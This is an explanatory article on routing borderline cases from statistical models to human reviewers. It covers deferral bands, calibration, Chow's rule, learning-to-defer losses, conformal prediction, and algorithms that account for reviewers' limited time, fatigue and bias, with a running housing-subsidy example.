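# Routing borderline cases to human reviewers, and how those reviewers behave

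## How borderline cases reach a human reviewer

To route borderline cases to human reviewers, an organization first has a statistical model score each case. Software decides the cases with very high or very low scores, and a person decides the ones in the middle. Lenders, mortgage insurers and immigration departments use versions of this scheme, and researchers have tried it in breast cancer screening. Skilled reviewers have limited time, and the model is most often wrong about cases in the middle, so it seems sensible to use their time there. Whether decisions improve depends on what reviewers do with the cases they receive.

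For example, a city housing office might receive 1,000 applications for a rent subsidy and run each one through a model built from past files. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a full check would find the applicant eligible. The software approves the 500 applications that score above 0.7 and refuses the 300 that score below 0.3. The other 200 go to caseworkers, who open the file, perhaps phone the applicant, and decide.

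The range from 0.3 to 0.7 is the deferral band, and the share of cases inside it, here 20%, is the deferral rate. Banks have long used such bands in credit scoring. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, describes "cut-off bands", ranges of credit scores that send an applicant to further review by a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, set the edges of the band by testing every pair of lower and upper limits on a grid. They keep the pair that gives the most accurate decisions overall without exceeding a maximum deferral rate, which represents the staff time the organisation has available.

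Researchers also call this scheme selective prediction or classification with a reject option, among other names. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on the subject, notes that a deferred case can instead go to a more powerful model or wait until someone collects more data. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, distinguishes deferral, a rule the organisation applies after the model answers, from abstention, an "I don't know" that the model learned to give in training.

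The cut-offs are meaningful only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the applications that score 0.7 turn out to be eligible, and likewise for other scores. Many scores are not calibrated. According to the FDIC, most credit scores only rank people by risk. The manual gives the example of a credit bureau's chart on which 1 borrower in 20 at a certain score goes bad, while the bank using the chart sees 5 in 20. Such a bank would be approving loans that fail at five times the expected rate, and no reviewer would see them, because the score lies outside the band. A score can also be calibrated for applicants as a whole but not for a group of them, which is why Public Law Project's *Explaining algorithms and automation* (2019), a set of slides from a British legal charity, calls for equal calibration between protected groups.

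With a calibrated score, the office can work out how many errors the model would make alone. Suppose the 200 middle cases are spread evenly over the band and the decision threshold, the score at which approval becomes the better choice, is 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 only if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. The model would refuse 100 applicants with an average score of 0.4, of whom 40 are eligible, and approve 100 with an average score of 0.6, of whom 40 are not. That makes 80 errors in 200 cases, or 60% accuracy. If the approved applications outside the band average 0.92 and the refused ones 0.08, the software makes another 64 errors among the 800 cases it settles, which caseworkers cannot correct because they don't review those cases.

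### Three arrangements that share a name

People use "human in the loop" for set-ups that have little in common, and a finding about one often doesn't apply to another.

In the housing office, a person decides the routed cases and never sees the rest. The US housing department works roughly this way with federally insured mortgages. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, an algorithm sorts nearly all applications into "Accept" and "Refer". An accepted loan normally needs no manual review, while a human underwriter must assess a referred one. Canada applies the idea to one part of a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, software approves the applicant's eligibility for routine visitor visas, then an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Neither country's system refuses anyone by itself, so the band of cases sent to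 a person has no lower limit. Under that policy, the housing office would also send its 300 low scorers to caseworkers, and the deferral rate would rise from 20% to 50%.

Evidence about this arrangement bears most directly on whether routing helps. Researchers can easily simulate routing by combining a model's answers with decisions that people made before any cases were routed to them. But such a simulation shows only what dividing the work this way would achieve if reviewers kept working exactly as before.

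In a second arrangement, a person decides every case and treats the model's output as advice. Public Law Project gives the example of a parole officer who reads a risk score before assessing an offender, and screening at child-protection hotlines often works the same way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls this the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside experts. Studies of advice can reveal automation bias, which is following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, and under-response, which is giving the advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. These studies are a weaker guide to routing, because their participants handle easy cases as well as hard ones and see the machine's answer, which the housing office might never show its caseworkers.

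In another arrangement, the machine decides and a person approves or vetoes the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person a "gate" if the decision has no effect until the person acts, and a "switch" if it takes effect anyway. A compulsory signature is a gate, even if signing has become routine. Logs of how often reviewers step in and how long they take are the natural place to look for inattention. But a reviewer who almost never objects may be careless or may be supervising a very accurate model, and telling which requires an independent check of whether the decisions were right.

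Real systems mix these roles. One officer may be a gate for admissibility and a switch for an eligibility approval that the software has already made. The mixture has legal consequences. Under draft guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person with the authority to change it has reviewed it (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). Spot checks do not suffice because the unchecked decisions have had no such review. On that reading, the housing office makes 800 solely automated decisions, however carefully its caseworkers review the other 200. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on European data protection law, treats this selective automation as one of five complications in applying the law to decisions with several stages. Sorting people into queues may itself be a decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026)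 gives the example of hospital software that ranks arriving patients by urgency.

### Why a risk score is not an uncertainty score

A case is borderline when its risk score, which estimates how likely a bad outcome is, falls close to the decision threshold. That threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For a lender that breaks even on applicants with a 10% chance of default, an applicant at 10% is borderline. An applicant at 50% is easy to refuse, even though the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Organisations that send their "high-risk" cases to staff sometimes describe this as routing the uncertain ones, but a high risk score doesn't mean that a case is difficult to decide.

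A score also doesn't show how much confidence it deserves. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), on prediction in medicine, defines a person's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same recorded characteristics. That estimate is subject to both aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the event itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about the best model. Suppose two applicants to the housing office both score 0.9. One resembles thousands of past files, while the other is self-employed with income from abroad, like only five people in the files. The software approves both. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that calibration gives the decision-maker no information about how far a particular estimate may be off. Calibration therefore doesn't help tell the two applicants apart,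 and a deferral band based on the score alone will miss the second.

The distinction also affects what a reviewer can add. The right document would establish whether someone is eligible for a rent subsidy, so a score of 0.5 mostly reflects missing information, which a caseworker can get by phone. Whether a borrower will lose a job next year is largely chance, so a loan officer can study the file at length and still predict no better than the model, unless the officer has facts that the model wasn't given.

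### Discretion, overrides and quieter departures

Discretion is a reviewer's formal or practical freedom to decide a case by their own judgment. A caseworker has almost no discretion under a rule that requires three payslips, but has much more under a standard that requires "reasonable proof of income", where they can choose to accept a letter from an employer. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, discusses discretion in what political scientists call street-level bureaucracies, which are courts, police departments, schools and welfare agencies whose staff apply general policy to particular people. These staff have to treat everyone alike while also responding to individual circumstances, and no neutral formula determines the balance. Discretion is therefore part of the reason for having a reviewer, as well as a source of inconsistency.

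An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the model's recommendation or default. For example, a supervisor might read an eviction notice and approve a subsidy for an applicant the software refused at a score of 0.25. Lenders distinguish low-side overrides, where a reviewer approves someone below the cut-off, from high-side overrides, where a reviewer refuses someone above it. Inside the deferral band there may be nothing to override, because the caseworker receives a file with no recommendation. This makes override rates from different systems hard to compare.

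Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without examining the case enough to detect an error. A manager who signs forty refusals in ten minutes is almost certainly doing it. The manager is still a gate in Baum and Laux's causal sense, since no refusal takes effect without the signature, but no longer stops any refusals. The ICO calls this kind of involvement a "token gesture".

Informal rule-bending is getting a wanted result by unofficial means. A caseworker who believes a family deserves the subsidy might leave some babysitting money out of the family's reported income, so that the score rises from 0.28 to 0.72 and the software approves the application. This works because wrong inputs produce wrong scores, as the FDIC observes of credit models. An override normally leaves a record, but this application would look like an ordinary automatic approval. Researchers therefore can't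 find rule-bending by counting overrides and have to look for altered inputs or talk to staff.

### Five assumptions behind the scheme

*READY or Not* (2026), discussing business software, points out that a deferral rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. To conclude that sending 200 cases to caseworkers improves decisions, the housing office has to assume five things.

1. **Reviewers beat the model on the routed cases.** The relevant quantity is the reviewer's edge: the reviewer's accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same routed cases. The model gets 60% of the band right. Caseworkers who get 75% right have an edge of 15 points and save the office 30 errors, while caseworkers at 55% add 10. Their accuracy over all 1,000 applications is beside the point, because most of those are easy.

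2. **Being routed a case does not change how reviewers work.** A caseworker may take a file's arrival in the queue as a hint that something is wrong with it, or may simply look harder. Bondi and colleagues note that earlier work on deferral generally assumed that people behave the same when they know they are part of a human-AI team. Canada's immigration department evidently sees a risk here. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), it trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval is no reason to refuse.

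3. **Volume does not change it either.** Three caseworkers with 35 hours each have about half an hour per file for 200 files. If the office widens the band until it holds 350, they have 18 minutes. Most methods for choosing a band treat reviewer accuracy as a fixed number all the same. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first framework to make accuracy depend on workload in learning to defer, the branch of the field that trains a model to choose between its own answer and a particular person's.

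4. **Reviewers apply the official standard.** The 75% in the first assumption counts a decision as correct if it matches the eligibility rules. A caseworker who approves a family just over the income limit has made an error by that count, though the caseworker might call it a proper use of discretion. Reviewers may also differ among themselves. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process*, on credit scoring, warns that subjective second reviews without clear and consistently applied guidelines can produce unlawful disparities between applicants.

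5. **Staff leave cases outside the band alone.** The calculation for the housing office takes the 800 automatic decisions as final. In practice organisations often leave a way back in. Mortgage staff must in some circumstances downgrade an "Accept" to manual review, and Canadian officers, as IRCC says of its visitor visa system, can overturn an automatic finding of eligibility. Used sparingly, such powers catch errors that the band misses. Used often, they undo the division of labour, and rule-bending can move cases across the edges of the band with no formal power at all. For bank examiners the FDIC puts the limit bluntly: a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score".

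## The theory of when to hand a case over

The limits of the housing office's deferral band, 0.3 and 0.7, follow from a short calculation, provided the office can say how bad a wrong decision is compared with the expense of a review. The calculation is more than fifty years old and ignores the possibility that the reviewer is also wrong. Much of the later theory corrects that omission.

### Chow's rule

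Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 1, a right decision a loss of 0, and a review a loss of d, whatever the reviewer decides. If a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of p, accepting that answer carries an average loss of 1 − p. A review carries a smaller loss when d is less than 1 − p, so the office should hand over every case in which the model's top probability is under 1 − d. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who wrote *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition.

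With two possible answers, the top probability is either the score or one minus the score, so the rule produces a band from d to 1 − d. The housing office's band corresponds to d = 0.3, so the office would accept three more wrong decisions to save ten reviews. At d = 0.1 the band would run from 0.1 to 0.9. At d = 0.5 it disappears, because a review then counts as half an error, and even a coin toss averages no more than that. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, follow most earlier work in assuming that d is below 0.5.

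Chow's paper also relates the error rate to the deferral rate, so an organisation can predict the effect of changing the band without checking any outcomes. The 200 files in the housing office's band have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. Raising d from 0.30 to 0.31 removes about ten of them from review, five at each edge. The model is wrong on about 30% of files with those scores, so the office avoids ten reviews but makes about three more errors, the same ratio of errors to reviews as the original d of 0.30.

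The prediction depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate cut-off for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the probabilities only need to put each case on the right side of each cut-off. At d = 0.2, for example, scores of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. In their method, one model approves only cases with a probability above 1 − d, another approves all cases above d, and a person reviews any case on which the two disagree.

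A harder problem is that few organisations know their d. Hu (2011) notes in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* that the costs of errors may be known in an application, but the cost of a referral generally is not. An organisation can instead cap the deferral rate, as Bondi and colleagues do, or fix the accuracy it requires of automatic decisions and refer as few cases as possible. Either choice implies a value of d, which the organisation can work out from the error rate at the edge of its band.

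### When one error is worse than the other

So far both kinds of error have cost the same. Suppose instead that approving an ineligible applicant (a false positive) costs c_FP and refusing an eligible one (a false negative) costs c_FN. For an applicant with score p, approval costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average and refusal costs p × c_FN. The two are equal at the decision threshold

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

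which is the formula in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, when right decisions cost nothing. If the office thinks that refusing an eligible family is nine times as harmful as paying a subsidy to an ineligible one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The office should then approve an applicant at 0.2 if it has to decide without a review, even though that applicant is probably ineligible. Elkan gives the example of a bank that blocks a large card payment which is most likely legitimate.

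"Borderline" now means near 0.1, and the band has to move as well. A review is better than a refusal when p × c_FN is more than d, and better than an approval when (1 − p) × c_FP is more than d. The band therefore runs from d/c_FN to 1 − d/c_FP, as Hu shows. With c_FP set at 1 and c_FN at 9, it looks like this:

| Cost of a review (d) | Deferral band |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 to 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
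| 0.8 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| 0.9 | closes at 0.10 |

When reviews are cheap, the band is wide and lopsided and still includes 0.5. As reviews become more expensive, the upper edge drops quickly and the band narrows toward 0.1. At d = 0.8, an office that kept its old band of 0.3 to 0.7 would be paying caseworkers to review files it should approve. It would also be automatically refusing applicants between 0.1 and 0.3, which at these costs is worse than either approving or reviewing them.

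### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Chow's rule uses the same d for every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the paper that introduced learning to defer, proves that this amounts to assuming the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. At the housing office, if reviews were free and caseworkers were wrong on 30% of files of every kind, handing over a file would result in 0.3 errors on average, and the best band would again run from 0.3 to 0.7. If they were wrong on 38%, the band should run from 0.38 to 0.62, and 80 of the 200 files should go back to the software.

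Real reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its uncertainty would pass those on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should keep them. It should also pass on more of the cases that the doctor knows well, even some that it is fairly confident about.

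The housing office could make both mistakes at once. Suppose the model is right on 58% of files from seasonal workers, while caseworkers are right on 55% because they can't predict next season's income either. On files from people who have just changed jobs, the model is right 80% of the time and caseworkers 97%, because they can phone the new employer. Chow's rule with d = 0.3 sends the seasonal workers' files to caseworkers, which lowers accuracy on those files by 3 percentage points, and leaves the job-changers' files with the model, although caseworkers would be 17 points more accurate on them.

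The learning-to-defer rule compares the two probabilities of being right. It hands over a case with recorded features x when

P(reviewer correct | x) ≥ the model's top probability for x

and if a review also takes time worth c(x), the office subtracts that from the left-hand side. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws the contrast directly: unlike Chow's rule, the best rule does not defer wherever the model is most uncertain. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes the right cases to hand over as those that are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert".

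The same comparison matters for fairness. If reviewers are biased against a group, Madras and colleagues propose that a less biased model decide more of that group's cases, even when its predictions are uncertain. If an organisation has little data on the group and routes by uncertainty alone, it would instead send most of the group's applications to the biased reviewers.

### Training a model to defer

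An organisation has to learn the rule from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from the errors of the whole system:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

x is the file, y the right answer and m the reviewer's answer. The classifier h gives the model's answer. The rejector r gives 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if the reviewer gets it. 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the second counts the reviewer's errors on the cases handed over. E is the average over all cases. This average is smallest when h gives the model's most probable answer and r follows the comparison rule above.

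A computer can't easily minimise this loss directly. Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, and a small adjustment usually changes no decision at all, so the count of errors gives no hint about which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth surrogate loss. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers, so that for a yes-or-no decision the network has three outputs, s(yes), s(no) and s(defer), which are positive and sum to 1. The loss on a single case is

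−log s(y) − 1{m = y} · log s(defer)

The first term is the ordinary training loss for a classifier, which shrinks as the network puts more weight on the right answer. The second term applies only if the reviewer got the case right, and it shrinks as the network puts more weight on deferring. If the reviewer got the case wrong, training therefore pushes the network only toward the right answer.

An example shows why this gives the right rule. If files are eligible with probability 0.6 and reviewers are right about them 75% of the time, the outputs that minimise the average loss are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.75, each divided by 1.75 so that they sum to 1. That gives 0.34 for yes, 0.23 for no and 0.43 for defer. "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to a reviewer, who has a 75% chance of being right, compared with 60% for answering yes automatically. Mozannar and Sontag also add an adjustable weight,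 α, to the first term of the loss on cases that the reviewer got right. A small α makes the network use less of its capacity on those cases and more on the ones that reviewers get wrong.

An organisation could instead train the model as usual, train a second model to predict when reviewers are right, and compare the two models' confidence on each case. This is simpler, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model it works equally well. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which it fails for a model that can only separate the answers with a straight line. The larger of two groups has a complicated pattern that the reviewer knows perfectly, and the smaller has a simple one. If the model is trained alone, its line is a compromise between the groups and fits neither. Training it together with the rejector sends the large group to the reviewer, so the line only has to fit the small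 group, which the model then gets right.

Mozannar and Sontag's own 2020 loss has a related weakness. They prove that it is consistent, which means that minimising it leads to the best possible rule if the model can represent any function. Real models can't represent every function. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), Mozannar and others later showed that minimising this loss may fail to find a model that makes no system errors, even when one of the permitted kind exists. Newer losses guarantee that minimising them will find such a model if it exists, and Mao and colleagues extend this guarantee to systems with several reviewers to choose from.

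For a housing office, the training data are likely to be a bigger obstacle than the loss function. Training requires past files for which the office knows both the reviewer's answer and the right one. Some of these must be the kind of file that the software will later decide itself, because the rejector has to learn where reviewers do worse than the model. Offices seldom establish the right answer independently. If they use the caseworker's decision instead, the caseworker is never wrong in the data, and the system defers everything. Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly synthetic data, saying that real decisions are hard to obtain. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops the usual assumption that a reviewer's accuracy stays fixed.

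### Chance and missing knowledge

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a reviewer who sees only what the model sees can't beat a model that uses that information perfectly. In the theory of deferral, handing a case over therefore helps only if the reviewer knows something the model doesn't. Actual models are imperfect, so a reviewer may also improve on the model's decision by interpreting the same file better.

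The model's score combines uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from missing knowledge. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to 100 borrowers who each have a true repayment probability of 0.5. It also gives 0.5 to 100 rent-subsidy applicants whose files each contain a handwritten letter that settles the case but that the model cannot read. If half of each group turn out positive, both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, and the model's squared error is 0.25 per case in both groups. The error for the borrowers is irreducible, because someone who knew every borrower's true probability would still have the same error. The error for the applicants is entirely reducible, because someone who read the letters would have no error.

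Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn the distinction between reducible and irreducible loss into a routing rule. The system can answer with a cheap model, route the case to an expensive "oracle" (a larger model or a human expert), or abstain. It should route the case when the reducible loss is greater than the cost of using the oracle. If the irreducible loss is high, the oracle would do badly too, so the system should abstain if the penalty for abstaining is low enough, and otherwise let the model answer. Routers that look only at total uncertainty also send the oracle cases whose outcomes are close to random, where it can do little better than the model.

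Peale and colleagues separate the two kinds of loss with a model that predicts a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. For the borrowers it should return "0.5 for everyone", and for the applicants "0 for half of them and 1 for the other half". They call the model higher-order calibrated if these ranges match reality. Checking this takes at least two independent labels per case, because two people who read the same applicant's letter will agree, while two coin tosses agree only half the time. They prove that a router with such a model can do nearly as well as any router that relies on the cheap model's predictions, and an organisation can change the costs without retraining the model.

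The method needs more than one independent outcome for the same case, so it suits tasks like labelling images better than forecasts about people. A borrower either defaults on a loan or doesn't, and no one can collect a second outcome for that loan. Peale and colleagues also assume that the oracle, here the human reviewer, is better than the model on every case, which a housing office can't take for granted about its caseworkers. Even where these assumptions hold, they found that the method had little advantage over simpler routers when the two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall together.

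Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do, since a phone call can settle a question that the file leaves open. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes a similar point about software agents that can question their users. Asking can resolve uncertainty that further reading would not, but asking people for facts they may not know wastes their patience. There is much less reason to include a caseworker who cannot make phone calls or request documents.

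Unfamiliar cases need separate treatment. Hu notes that researchers distinguish the "ambiguity reject" that Chow studied from a "distance reject", which hands a case over because it is far from anything in the data. The self-employed applicant with income from abroad is a candidate for a distance reject.

Routing is also harder when reviewers have information the router lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases on which the person is better, and that this is impossible in general when the person relies on information the system can't observe. For example, a model might be right on 60% of a set of files that look identical to the router. Caseworkers are right on 90% of the half where the employer answers the phone, and on 50% of the half where nobody answers. The router can use only their 70% average, so it sends them every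 file and the office gets 70% right. If it could predict which employers would answer, it would send only those files, and the office would get 75% right. If the caseworkers' average were below 60%, the router would send them nothing, and the office would lose the benefit of their greater accuracy on the files where the employer answers.

Better routing therefore means predicting the reviewer in more detail, and a system that could do this perfectly would not need the reviewer. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study the reverse arrangement, in which a person decides whether to hand a case to a machine. Here too, the person and the machine can each distinguish some cases that the other cannot. They show that pairing the person with the machine that is most accurate on its own can give arbitrarily worse joint results than using one designed for the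 cases it will actually receive. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, but they give efficient methods for several common situations.

### Setting the band by a guaranteed error rate

An organisation that distrusts its model's probabilities can set the band with conformal prediction, which turns any score into a list of plausible answers with a guaranteed rate of including the right one. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses this method for deferral. The organisation takes cases with known answers that it did not use for training, and for each one records how far the model's probability for the right answer fell short of 1. It then chooses a cutoff high enough to cover a set share of these shortfalls, say 90%. For a new case, it lists every answer whose probability falls short of 1 by no more than the cutoff. The list will contain the right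 answer at least 90% of the time, as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The model decides if only one answer is on the list, and a person decides if there are several.

For a yes-or-no decision, this method also produces a band around 0.5. If q is 0.7, both answers are on the list when the score is between 0.3 and 0.7. The organisation sets the cut-offs from a tolerated error rate, whereas Chow's method uses the cost of a review. A lower tolerated error rate means longer lists and more work for reviewers.

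The guarantee is easy to misread because it covers all cases together. In a yes-or-no decision, a list containing both answers always includes the right one, so every miss occurs in a case the software decides alone. The housing office's software makes 64 errors in its 800 automatic decisions. Its lists therefore miss the right answer for 6.4% of all 1,000 applications, but the error rate among automatic decisions is 8%.

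Bary and colleagues chose among several experts by how well each one distinguishes the answers on the list. They tested this on everyday photographs and on skin lesions, with simulated experts for the lesions. The method needed up to 91.3% fewer labelled examples per expert than learning to defer. Like Chow's rule, though, it doesn't check whether the expert is better than the model; it only picks the best available expert for an uncertain case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) addresses this by adding the cost of a review and the reviewer's error rate to the calculation, which gives a break-even point for deferral. In the simplest version, if an error costs £1,000, a review costs £50 and reviewers are wrong 30% of the time, a referral saves money only when the model's chance of error is above 35%.

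Organisations can also show the list to the reviewer, but *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether this helps. One group of researchers cautions that such lists do not automatically improve decisions, while another found that people were more accurate with them than with fixed-length lists.

### What routing gains

The gain from routing follows from the system loss. Outside the band the model decides with or without routing, so those cases cancel out. Inside it, the reviewer's accuracy replaces the model's. Therefore

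gain in accuracy = deferral rate × reviewer's edge

Suppose that 20% of cases fall in the band sent to reviewers, and that on those cases the model would be right 58% of the time and reviewers 70%. Reviewers are 12 points more accurate on these cases, so overall accuracy rises by 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 points, or 24 fewer errors per 1,000 applications. This is a modest improvement for 200 reviews, and it assumes that reviewers examine every file.

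If reviewers see the model's recommendation and approve half of the cases without examining them, their accuracy on that half is the model's, 58%, and the overall gain falls to 1.2 points. If their accuracy on the cases they do examine also drops to 62%, the gain is 0.20 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 points. If it drops below 58%, the office would do better to leave every case to the model.

| What reviewers do with the routed cases | Accuracy on routed cases | Gain in overall accuracy | Change in errors per 1,000 applications |
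|---|---|---|---|
| Examine all, 70% right | 70% | 2.4 points | 24 fewer |
| Approve half unexamined, 70% right on the rest | 64% | 1.2 points | 12 fewer |
| Approve half unexamined, 62% right on the rest | 60% | 0.4 points | 4 fewer |
| Approve half unexamined, 54% right on the rest | 56% | −0.4 points | 4 more |

The calculation assumes that the model's answer stands when a reviewer doesn't examine a case. But in the housing office, where caseworkers may see no recommendation, a tired caseworker might approve an application without examining it. If half the applicants in the band are eligible, these approvals would be right only 50% of the time, 8 points worse than the model. Approving half the files this way would cut the gain from 2.4 points to 0.4, even if caseworkers remained 70% accurate on the rest.

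Widening the band doesn't necessarily help either. It adds files on which the model is more confident, so unless reviewers are also better at those files, their edge over the model there is smaller than average. If an office's reviewers are 70% accurate, extending its band beyond 0.3 and 0.7 adds files on which the model is right more than 70% of the time. Reviewing those files makes decisions worse on average, even while the reviewers' edge across the whole band remains positive.

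Accuracy is also the wrong measure when one kind of error is worse than the other. The office described earlier considers a wrongful refusal nine times as harmful as a wrongful approval. In 100 routed cases, its model might make 42 errors, all wrongful approvals, for a total harm of 42. Reviewers might make only 30 errors, but if 5 of those are wrongful refusals, the total harm is 25 + 45 = 70. The reviewers are then 12 points more accurate than the model but do considerably more harm. In this situation, the office should replace the edge in the formula with the difference in average harm per case, and subtract the cost of the reviews.

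*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out an objective of this kind for software that reads financial documents. The objective adds up the losses on automatically accepted documents, the losses that remain after review and the cost of reviewing. To estimate these terms, an organisation would have to measure how often reviewers accept known machine errors in a sample, how often they "correct" an output that was already right, how long they take and how often they agree with one another. The paper is theoretical and measures none of these.

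## Algorithms that model reviewers' capacity, fatigue and bias

Standard learning-to-defer algorithms compare the reviewer's chance of being right with the model's on each case separately. They set no limit on how many cases a reviewer receives, and they assume the reviewer is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. Several papers from 2026 drop these assumptions. Their algorithms make fewer errors in tests, but most of those tests simulate reviewers with formulas or reuse answers that people gave earlier.

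### Sharing out limited reviewer time

Suppose the housing office's caseworkers would be more accurate than the model on 350 of the 1,000 applications but have time to review only 200. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the office should give them the 200 on which their expected accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. These are not necessarily the 200 the model is least sure about.

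With any number of people and models to choose from, the best rule gives case x to the agent a with the highest value of

μ_a(x) − λ_a

where μ_a(x) is the agent's chance of being right about x and λ_a is a "shadow price" for using up that agent's time. If the caseworkers' edge on the 200th file is 12 points, their price is 0.12 higher than the software's, and files with a smaller edge stay with the software.

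In practice, cases arrive one at a time and the office knows neither the accuracies nor the prices. Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the accuracies as it goes. In place of the price, it keeps a running count of how far each agent is above its target share. After every case, it adds 1 to the count of the agent that received it, subtracts each agent's target share from its count, and resets any negative count to zero. Before comparing agents, it subtracts half of each agent's count from its estimated accuracy.

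Suppose caseworkers should receive 20% of cases and the software 80%, and both counts start at zero. The first case goes to a caseworker, so the caseworkers' count rises to 0.8 and the software's stays at 0. The next case will go to a caseworker only if the caseworker's estimated edge over the software is more than 40 points. If the software takes it, the counts become 0.6 and 0.2, and the required edge falls to 20 points. After the software takes two more cases, the counts are 0.2 and 0.6, and the required edge is minus 20 points, so the algorithm will send a case to a caseworker even if the software is estimated to do better by up to 20 points.

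This happens because the target share is a fixed quota, so caseworkers receive 20% of the files whether or not they are better than the model on that many. Wu and colleagues also describe a version in which one agent, such as the model, can take any number of cases.

They tested the method on eight datasets, mostly with two agents, and compared it with assigning the same shares of cases at random. Its error rate was 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points lower. In one test, two classifiers had each learned to detect tumours from a different hospital's images, and each was right on 69% of images from a third hospital. With equal shares, random assignment would be wrong on 31% of the images, the same as either classifier alone. The algorithm was wrong on about 23%.

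Random assignment is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores what each agent is good at. Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary learning to defer, so the size of any improvement over it is unknown. Only one of the eight datasets involved a human agent, and it consisted of one person's recorded labels for 200 noisy images, each used ten times. On that dataset, the error rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points.

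### Reviewers who tire

Some people become less accurate as they work. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists' specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly called normal) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also analysed CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 online workers each labelled 200 small photographs. Even on this simple task, 18 workers (fewer than 1%) were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on their second hundred photographs than on their first. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

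*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* assumes that a reviewer's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases they have received so far in the session. It rises during a warm-up phase and then falls:

- up to case n₁: accuracy = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / n₁)²
- after case n₁: accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

The three w's are the reviewer's accuracy at the start, at the peak and when exhausted. Accuracy peaks at case n₁, the decline is half complete at case n₂, and k sets how steep the decline is. One of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 200 cases, starts at 90% and reaches 100% at the 10th case. Accuracy is still 98% at the 50th case but falls to 85% at the 75th and 72% at the 100th. n doesn't include cases that the model decides. The reviewer doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh.

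Under this assumption, sending a reviewer one case makes them slightly worse at later ones. Suppose a caseworker gets 80% of the first 20 files of the day right and 50% of the next 20, while the model gets 60% of all 40 right. A rule based only on the caseworker's 65% average sends them all 40 files, and they get 26 right. A rule that accounts for the decline sends them 20 and leaves the other 20 to the model, which gives 16 + 12 = 28 right. The rule should also send the files where the caseworker has the largest advantage over the model, because each file tires them equally.

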